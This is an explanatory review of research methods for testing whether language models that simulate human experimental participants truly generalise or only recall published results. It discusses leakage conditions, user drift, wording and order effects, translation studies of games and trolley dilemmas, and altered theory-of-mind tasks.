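A perturbed item is a poor test of generalisation if the model trained on that item too. Besides their rule against any overlap between test set and training data, Ludwig and colleagues derive a more exact condition, which allows some. It tells a researcher when a model's score on the tested scenarios will hold for a wider population of scenarios. In simplified notation, the condition is

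E[ Σ D × ( P(t | D = 1) ÷ P(t) − 1 ) × error ] = 0

E is the expected value, and the sum covers every scenario in the population. D is 1 if the researcher tests the scenario and 0 otherwise, and t records whether the scenario was actually in the training data. The error measures how far the model's answer is from people's. The ratio shows how much we learn about whether a scenario was in the training data from knowing that the researcher chose it. If we learn nothing, the ratio is 1, so the term in brackets is 0 and the condition holds.

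Suppose that half of all possible scenarios about apologies are in the model's training data, but a researcher takes test scenarios from journals, and 90% of those are in the training data. The model's average error is 0.1 on scenarios it trained on and 0.5 on the others. The average error is therefore 0.30 across all possible scenarios, but 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.14 in the study. The bracket equals 0.9 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = 0.8 for scenarios in the training data and 0.1 ÷ 0.5 − 1 = −0.8 for the others. Multiplying the bracket by the error for each half and averaging the results gives (0.8 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = −0.16, which is the study's average error minus the population average.

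Researchers can satisfy the condition without access to the training data. They define a finite population of scenarios and choose the test items at random, which makes the ratio 1 because random selection does not depend on which texts a developer collected. Hullman and colleagues explain how to do this with simulated participants. For example, the researcher varies the parameters of a cooperation game, such as the number of players and the money each starts with, and treats every combination as one scenario. People and the model then respond to a random selection, as in the games that Manning and Horton sampled in 2025. The resulting estimate of accuracy is valid for the whole population of scenarios, even if the model has memorised some of them.

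That last property limits what random sampling can reveal about memorisation. In the apology example, a random sample would correctly estimate the average error at 0.30, but that average combines an error of 0.1 on familiar scenarios with 0.5 on new ones. To measure generalisation, a researcher needs the 0.5, and can get it only by sampling from scenarios that were not in the training data.

Telling the model to ignore what it knows is not a reliable substitute. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of each description for 10,000 bills from the US Congress, and it completed 344 of them exactly. When they told it to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction, it still completed 330 exactly. With financial headlines, a similar instruction raised the number of exact completions from 60 to 73.

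### Accurate answers and wrong effects

A model can avoid leakage and answer much as people do, yet still give the wrong treatment effect. The second condition that Ludwig and colleagues set out therefore concerns the quantity that the researcher wants to estimate. Swapping human responses for the model's must not change the averages that determine this quantity:

E[ g(model responses, X; θ) ] = E[ g(human responses, X; θ) ] for every value of θ

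Here θ is the quantity to estimate, X includes the experimental condition, and g is a function chosen so that its average over human responses is zero when θ has its true value. If θ is the average response, g is the response minus θ.

In an experiment with two conditions, the requirement becomes much simpler, because

model's effect = human effect + average error in the treatment condition − average error in the control condition

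The model's average error must therefore be the same in both conditions. Hullman and colleagues attribute this version of the requirement to Perkowski (2025). Equal errors cancel, as in the bicycle example. A model that is 0.13 too high in one condition and 0.13 too low in the other has an average error of zero across the two, but it turns a human effect of 0.20 into 0.46, which is what model A produced. Hullman and colleagues also cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of items correctly. A regression using its labels gave an estimate that was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

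A researcher cannot check this condition without human responses to the same materials, and Hullman and colleagues remark that anyone already confident it holds would not need the simulation. Both groups of authors recommend collecting some human data and using them to correct the model's output. In the simplest version, people answer a random subset of the items, and the researcher measures the model's average error on that subset and subtracts it from the model's average on all the items. A fresh human baseline can also be used for this correction. The gains so far are modest. In one application to moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

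### Treatments that also change the person or the setting

In a human experiment, random assignment ensures that people who see a high price do not differ systematically from people who see a low one. A prompt describes a simulated participant only in part, and the model fills in the rest. If the details it fills in about the shopper or the shop change with the price, the two conditions differ in more than the price.

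Gui and Toubia demonstrated this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023) with 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices from zero to twice the normal price. They left blanks in the prompt and asked GPT-4o mini to fill them in. When the product's price was higher, the model filled in a higher price for the simulated customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and more days until the product expired. These associations are realistic, since a high price often indicates an expensive shop, but an experimenter who sets a price at random does not change what the customer paid last time.

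The simulated purchases were also unrealistic. Among about 1,000 people who took the same survey, demand fell as the price rose. In the simulation, demand rose at first and then fell, even when Gui and Toubia left out the price of zero. They argue that the prompt is ambiguous. A reader could take it to mean either what a customer does when someone sets the price at $5 or what a customer does when the price happens to be $5. These questions have different correct answers, so no single answer can be right for both, however capable the model is.

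*The Illusion of Intervention*, from Google DeepMind and Carnegie Mellon University, develops the argument into a general account of bias. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, call the problem "user drift" and express it as

observed effect = true effect + bias from comparing different simulated people

Suppose an advertisement raises willingness to buy by 0.3 points for any given person. If the advertisement also leads the model to simulate a richer customer, and this adds 0.2 points, the experiment will show an effect of 0.5. If it leads the model to simulate a poorer customer instead, the measured effect will be smaller than 0.3.

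Their test for drift uses negative control outcomes, which are characteristics that the treatment cannot change, such as the participant's race. The researcher gives the same persona each treatment, asks about the characteristic and compares the answers using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of proportions. If 40% of the answers are "Democrat" in one condition and 60% in the other, and the rest are "Republican", the distance is 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

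Lin and colleagues applied the test to six models. In one experiment, simulated participants read a statement for or against prioritising border security and answered a question about illegal immigration. In two others, they discussed a book or a film with an AI agent that praised or criticised it. The negative controls shifted in most cases, though two models showed very little drift in the film experiment.

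Even without drift, some distance appears by chance. Lin and colleagues ran 30 trials per persona for most models, which would produce an average distance of about 0.10 on a question with two equally likely answers. They ran five for Gemini 3 Flash, which would produce about 0.25. Some of their controls are also less reliable than race, such as the participant's views on health care and climate change, which a statement about border security might influence in people as well.

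Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- **Specify more about the participant and the setting.** When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than its competitor and never otherwise, because mentioning the other price made it too important. In another test, adding a measure of how easily each person spends money to 14 demographic details cut the average error in purchase probability from 0.225 to 0.097. Adding further traits, up to a total of 30, raised it again to 0.193.
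- **Add only details relevant to the treatment and outcome.** Lin and colleagues asked the model for such details after each treatment, picked one of its answers at random and fixed it in both conditions. They repeated this until the drift was small. It reduced drift for many models but did little for GPT-OSS-20B, and adding general demographic details sometimes made drift worse.
- **Describe the experiment to the model.** Gui and Toubia told models that the price was random and that the customer didn't know this. Errors fell by between 1% and more than 60%, depending on the model.

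The last remedy is the easiest to apply. It reduced GPT-4o mini's average error from 0.532 to 0.397, but the starting point was very poor, since always answering 50% could not give an average error above 0.5. The new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so the improvement may not be due to the description of the experiment alone. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), which sets out standards for psychological research with language models, warns that such a description may alter the process the researcher wants to simulate. It also creates a problem for studies of memorisation, because a model told that it is predicting an experiment's result may be more likely to recall a matching published experiment.

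*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) offers a different test, which allows a model to infer whatever the prompt leaves open. For example, if the prompt changes only a user's attitude to risk, the model may also choose a different colour of phone case. The prompt therefore states that the user has no preference about the colour, and the test checks whether the model's choice stays the same when the attitude to risk changes. If the choice still changes, that is harder to justify as a reasonable guess.

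In a perturbation test, a formal paraphrase of the bicycle vignette may lead the model to imagine an older or better-educated participant, so the effect could change even though the meaning did not. Asking the model for the participant's age and education after both versions would help to detect this.

### Other reasons for failing

A model may fail a perturbation test because it is too weak to follow the new version, so failure does not prove that the original match came from memory. Ludwig and colleagues cite a model that could reliably work out (9/5)x + 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but not (7/5)x + 31. The familiar formula clearly helped, but the failure also shows that the model was poor at arithmetic. A researcher can check whether a model has understood a perturbed vignette by asking simple factual questions, such as what the neighbour apologised for. If the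 model answers these correctly and still shows the wrong effect, misreading is a less likely explanation.

A model may also treat an unusual edit as a mistake. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes an edited version of the Fibonacci puzzle, which asks how a population of rabbits grows. The edit makes the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. One model rejected this reading as too trivial to be intended, read the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and gave the familiar growing sequence. Knowledge of the original puzzle did affect the answer, but the model had detected the edit and treated it as an error. People also correct apparent typing errors, so some might do the same, and testing people on the edited puzzle would show how many. The researcher can also state in the prompt that the wording is intentional.

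Refusals can look like missing effects. GPT-OSS often declined to answer in some of the experiments by Lin and colleagues, who recorded these responses as "Unknown". If a model refuses more often after an edit, the measured effect may shrink because fewer real answers remain. Researchers should therefore report refusals separately for each version and condition.

Post-training, in which developers teach a model how to respond to users, can have a similar result. In the border security experiment, the observed effect for Gemini 3 Flash settled at zero. Lin and colleagues think this is probably because Google trains the model to stay neutral on sensitive subjects. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which models made more rational choices than people do. A model trained to be agreeable might also forgive the neighbour with or without an apology, yet still predict other people's responses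 correctly. A researcher can check by asking the model what most people would answer, and by testing a version without post-training, if one is available.

Failure rates can also depend on how the researcher chose the items. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), item writers edited famous puzzles to make their solutions trivial, with instructions to check that large models still got the edited versions wrong. Such a collection shows that these failures exist, but not how often an ordinary edit would cause one.

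### Other reasons for passing

A model may pass a perturbation test because the perturbed version was also in its training data. Famous experiments, including Asch's, have many published variants, and a researcher who independently thinks of one may be testing the model's recall of the paper that published it. Newly written items can leak too. Ludwig and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers may have exposed 263 test collections to OpenAI by submitting them to its models.

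A simple rule can also produce the right answer. For example, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a congressional bill would pass the House of Representatives 91.2% of the time, but always predicting failure would have been right 92.6% of the time, because only 7.4% of the bills passed. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), a study of how models handle altered puzzles, uses the term "fortuitous correctness" for a reasoning step that reaches a correct conclusion from a flawed premise.

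Model B could have matched people in a similar way. Suppose any unfamiliar wording makes its answers less decisive and cuts its effects by about 60%. Its effect would then fall from 0.50 to 0.20 whatever the edit meant. To rule this out, a researcher could add an equally unfamiliar edit that makes the effect larger in people, such as an apology that comes with a gift. Model B would fail this test if unfamiliar wording always shrank its effects.

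Finally, the researcher may have tried several prompts and reported only the one that worked. Ludwig and colleagues asked five models to classify financial headlines, using nine prompts for each. The choice of model and prompt could change the size and even the direction of the estimated link with stock returns. In the earlier calculation, a model relying on recall had a 30% chance of passing, but with five independent prompts its chance of passing at least once is 83%. A reported pass then raises the probability of generalisation only from 0.50 to about 0.55. The researcher can avoid this problem by choosing the prompt on one set of scenarios and running the test on another.

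## Rewording, reordering and translating an experiment

Survey researchers have long known which changes to a question affect people's answers. Asking whether a government should forbid something can give a different result from asking whether it should not allow it, although the two questions mean the same thing. A typing error makes little difference. Both facts can be used to test a simulated participant, which should change its answers when people do and otherwise keep them the same.

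### Typing errors, paraphrases and answer order

In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (2023), Tjuatja and colleagues gave nine models 2,578 pairs of multiple-choice questions, each consisting of an original and a modified version. Some modifications targeted five biases known from human surveys, such as the forbid/allow difference and the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the list. The others were three kinds of typing error. No model showed the human pattern for all five biases, and typing errors significantly changed the answers of every model. Llama 2 70B behaved most like people, but typing errors affected its answers in the question sets for three of the five biases.

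Later models give steadier answers. In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) asked nine models 62 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. They changed each question in ten ways and asked every version 25 times, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews. A question counted as fully robust if the changed version produced exactly the same distribution of answers as the original. When they reversed the order of the answer options, 69% of questions were fully robust for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and none for Llama 3.2 1B. Paraphrasing a question affected most models more than replacing single words with synonyms.

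This criterion is very strict. If a model picks one of two options 80% of the time, two sets of 25 answers to an unchanged question will split identically only about one time in seven. Smaller models answer more randomly, so their low scores partly reflect noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the effect of answer order, because all nine models chose an option more often when it came last than when it came first. The increase ranged from 5% to more than twentyfold.

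Not every test finds a preference for the last option. *Questioning the survey responses of LLMs* tested 43 models on the American Community Survey, a US census questionnaire, and found that the order and labels of the options governed the answers. The models tended to choose whichever option was labelled "A". Order effects in people are generally modest.

In 2026, researchers found anything from almost no order effect to a very large one:

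- *AuAu* (2026), a test for authoritarian attitudes in models, reversed the answer options in a multiple-choice questionnaire. The average score across models rose by only 0.03, and the models' scores in the two orders had a correlation of 0.93.
- *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) used Phi-3-mini, a much smaller model, and found an average shift of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated a 2019 experiment on gender and professions, in which half the subjects read about a man first and half about a woman first. The order had no significant effect on people. It explained about 0.2% of the variation in their answers that other factors left unexplained, compared with 12% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 27% for GPT-4o.

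The percentages in the last study exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because models vary less than people, so the same shift explains more of their variation. But the size of the order effect also differed greatly between professions in models, but not in people. This matters for experiments because an order effect that differs between conditions does not cancel out of the treatment effect.

Researchers usually deal with a model's preference for a position by showing half the simulated participants the options in one order and half in the other. The average is then free of any overall preference for a position, but it may not mean much. For example, a model that always picks the last of two options will split 50:50 under this procedure and look like a divided population.

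The instructions that set up the simulated participant also matter. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) paraphrased only these role-playing instructions, for example from "You are participating" to "Imagine you are a person". Across three wordings, the score for agreement with human findings varied by 1.3 to 13.3 percentage points, depending on the model and the study, and both extremes came from the same model, DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who finds that the wording has little effect in one experiment therefore cannot assume the same for the next.

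### Stable answers that are still wrong

A model that passes all these tests is not necessarily a good simulation, since it could also recognise a paraphrased experiment or recall its finding. The greater stability of newer models could come from better reading comprehension or from recognising more experiments whatever the wording.

A model can also give stable results without recalling the human result or simulating people well. *Consistently Wrong* (2026), on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, describes a test by Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr. They ran a 123-variable survey about plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, with a new human sample each time. They also generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini, and scored how consistently each method reproduced its own results from wave to wave.

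| Source of the answers | Consistency across waves |
|---|---|
| Many respondents generated from a single prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas first, then a larger sample built from them | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best synthetic method was thus almost exactly as repeatable as a human survey. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate methods improved agreement far less than they improved consistency. Jahn and colleagues repeated one survey without rewording it, and a survey has no treatment effect to reproduce. Their result still shows that a model can give the same answer every time and be wrong about people.

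A model can match people's average answers and still simulate them poorly. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) compared four small models with World Values Survey respondents, on both their average answers and the correlations between answers. In some societies, for example, people who want a larger role for religion are also more likely to want mothers of young children to stay at home. In its best set-up, Mistral's average answers were about as close to the American ones as those of another Western country would be. But its answers were too strongly correlated with each other, and the pattern of correlations was much further from the American one (a distance of 1.62) than any two national populations' patterns were from each other (0.64 to 0.95).

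Part of that rigidity may come from the procedure, because Libovický asked all the questions in one conversation, where the model could read its earlier answers. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) finds that the influence of earlier answers on later ones differs between models, releases and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation). Asking each question in a new conversation removes this influence, but then the researcher cannot study how one participant's answers fit together.

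### What translation removes and what it leaves

Translation is the most thorough way to reword an experiment because it changes every word. A model that could only continue the English text of Milgram's instructions from memory could not continue a Finnish translation.

A model can still recall an experiment's finding after the experiment has been translated. Models trained mostly on English text can answer questions in other languages about things they probably learned from English sources, although not always as well. The most famous experiments also appear in textbooks, encyclopaedias and lecture notes in many languages, so a model's training data may include Milgram's result in Finnish too. A learner who receives electric shocks is as recognisable in Finnish as in English, so the model can still identify the experiment. If it gives the published result after translation, we can therefore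 rule out word-for-word recall of the English original, but not much else.

If translating an experiment changes the result, the cause is hard to identify. People in different countries answer many questions differently, so a model that responds differently in Finnish may be simulating Finns correctly. Alternatively, the translation may have altered the meaning, the model may be worse at Finnish, or it may be unable to recall in Finnish a result it memorised in English.

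### The 11–20 money request game

In *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024) looked for an experiment that models were unlikely to have memorised. They chose a game that Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein published in 2012. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets an extra 20 shekels.

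The safe choice is 20. A player who expects the other to choose 20 does better with 19, which pays 19 + 20 = 39. If the other player reasons the same way and chooses 19, the best choice is 18, which pays 38, and so on. Each step below 20 counts as one more level of reasoning about the other player. Gao and colleagues give 17, or three steps, as the typical choice among the 108 original players. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) estimates people's average depth in this game at 1.78 steps.

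Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times with each of eight models in early 2024. The advanced models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, nearly always chose 19 or 20. GPT-3.5's choices covered the whole range and were more spread out than people's. No model's distribution matched the human one. Some of the models' explanations misstated the rules, for example by giving the bonus to the player who asked for one shekel more.

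The researchers then gave the instructions in English, Chinese, Spanish and German. The models' choices varied by language even though the rules stayed the same. In Chinese, GPT-3.5 used intermediate depths of reasoning more often than it did in English, while GPT-4 reasoned less deeply than it did in English. Telling the models to play as a "rational" or a "human" player also changed their choices.

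Loss of recall is unlikely to explain these shifts. Gao and colleagues asked each model 100 times to reproduce the game's instructions, and only Claude 3 Sonnet ever succeeded, 2.9% of the time. For the beauty contest, a much better-known game that tests the same kind of reasoning, the models succeeded 75% to 100% of the time. Reciting instructions tests only recall of the text, but the models' choices did not match the published human choices in English either, so the shifts cannot be a loss of that match in translation.

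The game is therefore a useful control, because it shows that changing the language can change a model's behaviour considerably even when memory of the result plays little or no part. If a model stopped matching people once the beauty contest was translated, the same general instability could be responsible. We cannot tell from the study whether the shifts match how speakers of each language play, because it compared every language with the same 108 players. Chinese and German speakers might play differently from them, and from each other.

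### A translation fault that looks like cooperation

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, combined translation with a change that should not matter in theory. Pairs of agents running on the same model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with these penalties to keep as low as possible:

| | Other player defects | Other player cooperates |
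|---|---|---|
| You defect | 6 each | 0 for you, 10 for the other |
| You cooperate | 10 for you, 0 for the other | 2 each |

The researchers multiplied all the penalties by one of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. In standard game theory, this doesn't change the best choice, just as switching from pounds to pence wouldn't. They used five models and five languages (English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic), with 10,000 games in all.

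Cooperation rates changed with the scale in all five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed least, with rates between 37% and 45%, and Grok 4.20 changed most, from 27% to 91%. For every model, the gap between the highest and lowest cooperation rates across scales was about twice as large in some languages as in others. The gap was largest in English for four of the five models, but the language with the most cooperation differed from model to model.

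The models' play was least steady in English, the language in which most research on the game has appeared. If memorised results kept play steady, one would expect the opposite. But familiar text may still play a role, because a model that learned the game from English texts with small whole numbers might change its play most when English prompts use penalties of 0.06 or 6,000. The pattern also doesn't show that the models are unlike people, since human players respond to the size of the stakes too, though usually modestly, and the study had no human players.

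Han and colleagues point out a more basic flaw in their comparison between languages. They used existing prompt templates without alteration, and the Arabic and Chinese versions list the outcomes as penalties but tell the player to maximise a reward. If a player took the numbers for rewards, cooperating would bring 10 instead of 6 against a defector, and 2 instead of 0 against a cooperator. A purely selfish player would then always cooperate, and the study would record that self-interest as full cooperation.

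A reader who did not know about this sentence could easily have attributed a high cooperation rate in Chinese to Chinese culture. Han and colleagues draw no cultural conclusions and treat the five versions as five different stimuli. Comparisons between scales within one language remain sound because the faulty sentence is the same at every scale.

Each agent received a line describing it as cooperative or selfish, and at every scale Qwen3 and Grok cooperated more when described as selfish. Confusing penalties with rewards would produce this result, so some models may misread the penalties more generally, but the data do not establish the cause.

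### Patience in 22 languages

For some languages, published findings predict a difference between responses in English and responses in translation. German speakers can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow", whereas English generally requires "will" or "going to". Several studies have found that speakers of languages like German, which need no marker for the future, save more and plan further ahead.

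In *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, Goli and Singh (2023) tested whether models show the same pattern. They offered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number later, with 63 combinations of delay and interest rate in each of 22 languages. They then estimated a yearly discount rate from GPT-4's choices. A higher rate means less patience. At a rate of 100%, a token a year from now is worth half a token today.

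| | Languages that need no future marker | Languages that need one | People in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answer only | 172% to 195% | 195% to 221% | below 100% |
| GPT-4, explaining its reasoning first | 121% to 137% | 130% to 147% | below 100% |

The ranges for GPT-4 are 95% confidence intervals. The difference between the two groups of languages is in the direction expected from the human studies, but GPT-4 was far more impatient than people in both. In a further test with dollars in English, its rate was 119%, compared with 4% to 30% in human studies. With kroner in Danish, it was 129%, compared with 25% to 28%. Danish needs no future marker, so GPT-4 should have been more patient than in English, but it was slightly less patient, although the gap is within the margin of error.

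GPT-3.5 was also more patient in the languages without a future marker. But unlike people's choices, its choices did not depend on the interest rate, so it was as likely to wait for a 5% return as for a 200% one. A model can thus reproduce a published difference in patience between groups of languages while lacking the basic human tendency to wait more often for a higher return.

Several explanations fit the pattern. People may write about money and waiting differently in different languages, and the models may have learned this. The research on grammar and saving, which was well known by 2013, may also have been in their training data. Or the translations may differ in tone, since GPT translated the prompts. Goli and Singh did not expect this to alter the meaning, but suggest checking with another translation service. The groups also contain only 10 and 12 languages, and individual languages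 differed widely. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay and 5% in Russian, so a few unusual translations could affect the comparison.

More recent reasoning models are still limited in this respect. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) compared several models with a human sample. DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think of the future, but adjusted their decisions only partly to a person's identity or location.

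### Trolley problems and human answers by country

Researchers need to know how speakers of each language respond to tell a faithful shift from an error. The Moral Machine experiment supplies such data. Its website asked visitors which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit, and collected about 40 million answers from 233 countries and territories. The groups differed in age, sex, fitness, social status, number and species.

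Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, wrote 460 trolley dilemmas and used Google Translate to put them into 107 languages. They presented each dilemma with the two groups in both orders. For each of 19 models they calculated six proportions, such as how often the model spared the young over the old or humans over pets, and compared them with those of people in the countries where the language is spoken. The misalignment score is the distance between the two sets of proportions, and ranges from 0 for a perfect match to about 2.45.

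Only three of the models, all from the Llama 3 family, scored below 0.6. Every model's preferences varied between languages. If the models gave human-like answers because they remembered English texts, they should have matched people less well in languages with fewer speakers, where less has presumably been written about the experiment. Jin and colleagues found no such relationship for most models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.58 in both English and Icelandic, 0.37 in Luxembourgish and 0.68 in Spanish.

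This is the best evidence so far that a model's agreement with people does not depend on the language in which a study is famous, but it has weaknesses. The number of speakers does not reliably indicate how much text a language has. Bengali, for example, has many times more speakers than Swedish but far less text online. Libovický also cites a study in which GPT-4o erred about a society's values up to five times as often in languages with few digital resources.

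A model can also get a good misalignment score without understanding the dilemmas. Suppose, with invented figures, that people spare the first-named kind of character 80%, 70%, 70%, 60%, 60% and 60% of the time on the six dimensions. A model that could not read the language and guessed would average 50% on each dimension and score 0.45. So would a model that always picked the first group listed, because every dilemma appears in both orders. In Hungarian and Kazakh, among other languages, Llama 3.1 70B spared the fitter person about 50% of the time, which could reflect either a real lack of prejudice or guessing.

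Jin and colleagues generated their own dilemmas and translations, so no model could have memorised the exact text. But the findings were not new, and a model could still have learned from news coverage that people prefer to spare humans, children and larger groups.

They also tested five paraphrases of the prompt with two Llama models in 14 languages. In 75.9% of cases, at least four of the five paraphrases led to the same choice. At least four of five coin tosses would match 37.5% of the time, so the models were much more consistent than chance, but wording still considerably affected their choices.

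*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) compared five models with the same human data, using 6,500 scenarios in ten languages. It found Llama 3 especially far from human values, with a preference for saving fewer people over more, whereas Jin and colleagues had placed it among the models closest to people. Jin and colleagues had noticed that the word "swerving" biased models and replaced it with a plain list of the two groups. Differences of this kind in the prompt may explain the conflicting results.

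### How to separate the explanations

Suppose that the apology in the bicycle experiment raises willingness to lend by 1.2 points in English, both in people and in a model, but by only 0.5 points in the model in Finnish (all figures here are invented). The researcher can narrow down the cause in three steps.

In back-translation, a second translator who has not seen the original turns the Finnish text back into English. If "returns it a day late" comes back as "returns it the next day", the neighbour may have done nothing wrong, and the apology no longer makes sense. The same check would probably have exposed the faulty goal sentence in the prisoner's dilemma prompts.

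As a baseline, native Finnish speakers read the same Finnish text that the model received. If their effect is also about 0.5, the model has predicted them correctly. The back-translation then helps show whether Finns care less about apologies or the translation is bad, because a bad translation misleads people too. If their effect is 1.2, the model's prediction is wrong, and a cultural difference cannot explain the error.

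If a model relies on recall to reproduce an experiment, translating the experiment should shrink the effect most in languages where little has been written about it. Models are usually worse at those languages anyway, so the researcher also needs an unpublished experiment of similar difficulty, with human answers in each language. If the model keeps 90% of the effect in the unpublished experiment but only 40% in the famous one, lost recall is the likely cause of the difference. If it keeps 40% in both, it is probably worse at the language.

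Questionnaires that add several answers into one score need a further check. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of simulated survey respondents in Lithuanian, explains that scores from two languages can be compared directly only if the questions group together in the same way in both. In English, three questions might all measure trust, while in translation one of them measures politeness. With a model the problem arises twice, because it learned mainly from English and then answers in Lithuanian.

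No study described here took all these steps, but most took at least one.

| Study | Translation | Human comparison | Evidence on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goli and Singh | GPT translated the prompts | Discount rates from earlier experiments | None |
| Gao and colleagues | Same rules in four languages | The 108 original players, for every language | Asked models to reproduce the instructions |
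| Jin and colleagues | Google Translate, with a review of some major languages and crowdworkers' ratings for 44 | Answers by country | Compared languages with many and few speakers |
| Han and colleagues | Existing templates, two of them faulty | None | None |
| Libovický | Native speakers corrected machine translations against the official ones | National survey samples | None |

Libovický took the most care over the wording, but covered only English, German and Czech, which all have plenty of text online. Jin and colleagues covered the languages where recall should be weakest, but their human data came from an illustrated website rather than from people reading the translated dilemmas. They also lacked a less famous experiment as a control, so a model that had learned the Moral Machine's findings in English and applied them in every language would have produced much the same results.

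## Small edits that change the meaning of a scenario

An adversarial item keeps nearly all the words of a scenario but changes the right response. For example, a customer tells a shop owner that she has given him too much change, which most people would call honest. If "much" is changed to "little", he is only asking for his own money. People should think less highly of the second customer, but a model that relies on surface matching should rate the two about equally.

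### Popcorn in a transparent bag

In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz tested GPT-3 on well-known decision problems. It showed some of the same biases as people, but small changes to the vignettes could make its answers badly wrong. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) report in *Machine Psychology* that later models have largely lost these biases. They suggest that the newer models may reason well enough to avoid the errors, or that the problems may have leaked into the training data.

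A longer dispute concerned theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe, want or feel. Psychologists often test it with false-belief tasks. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before and cannot see inside it. Anyone who keeps track of what Sam knows will say she expects chocolate.

Michal Kosinski gave tasks like this to 11 language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks for the study to prevent memorisation. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do. Kosinski concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models without anyone intending it, or the classic tasks do not measure it.

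Tomer Ullman, a Harvard psychologist, replied in 2023 by making apparently trivial changes to the tasks. In one version, the bag is transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label should not fool her. GPT-3.5 and several other models still answered that she believed the bag contained chocolate.

The two results are compatible. Kosinski's tasks were new, so a model could not have memorised them, but they kept the plot of the classic test. A model can learn from many such stories that a character who reads a misleading label believes it. That rule gives the right answer when the bag is opaque but fails when it is transparent, because the character can see what is inside.

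Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) later argued in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the two sides of the dispute had been asking different questions. Researchers who reported success mostly asked whether models give the same answers as people, while those who reported failure asked whether models reach those answers in the same way. A lookup table of products, for example, would give the same answers as a person doing multiplication, but without calculating them.

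Hu and colleagues also point out weaknesses in the altered tasks. A 2024 experiment by Strachan and colleagues found that people do worse on them too, although models do even worse. Ullman had assumed that people would find them easy. The transparent-bag version tests more than theory of mind, since the reader has to connect the plastic's transparency with what Sam can see. Some versions add that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag. People wouldn't normally mention something so obvious, so a reader may take it as a hint that Sam can rely only on the label.

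Success on altered tasks can also mislead. Hu and colleagues call it "training away" when a developer trains a model on the items it failed. The model then passes those items, though its method may be no better. Outsiders cannot rule this out for commercial models, which developers can update at any time.

### Newer models on new alterations

For this reason, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote 14 new items instead of using the published ones, two for each of seven kinds of alteration based on Ullman's. They gave them to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a Claude model, all of which write out their reasoning before they answer. They also tested Claude with its reasoning switched off. A model earned full marks on an item if both its answer and its explanation were correct, and half marks if it came close or corrected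 itself when questioned.

Claude with reasoning earned full marks on five of the seven kinds of alteration. The other three reasoning models earned 85% to 90% of the marks, and Claude without reasoning earned 70%. In one scenario that Claude without reasoning got wrong, Jake puts toys into a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Claude first answered that Jake believed the box contained shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer, explaining that Jake had packed the box. De Haan and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps models more reliably find answers they can already reach, but does not give them a new ability.

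Every model except GPT-5 scored zero on the remaining two kinds of alteration, and GPT-5 got only half marks on two of the four items. In one item, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves for school, and Lin then moves it to a suitcase. Claude wrote "This is a classic false belief task" in its reasoning and answered that Adu would look on the chest. In the classic test the object is usually hidden inside something, but here the flower is in plain view on top of the chest, so Adu would presumably see at once that it had gone.

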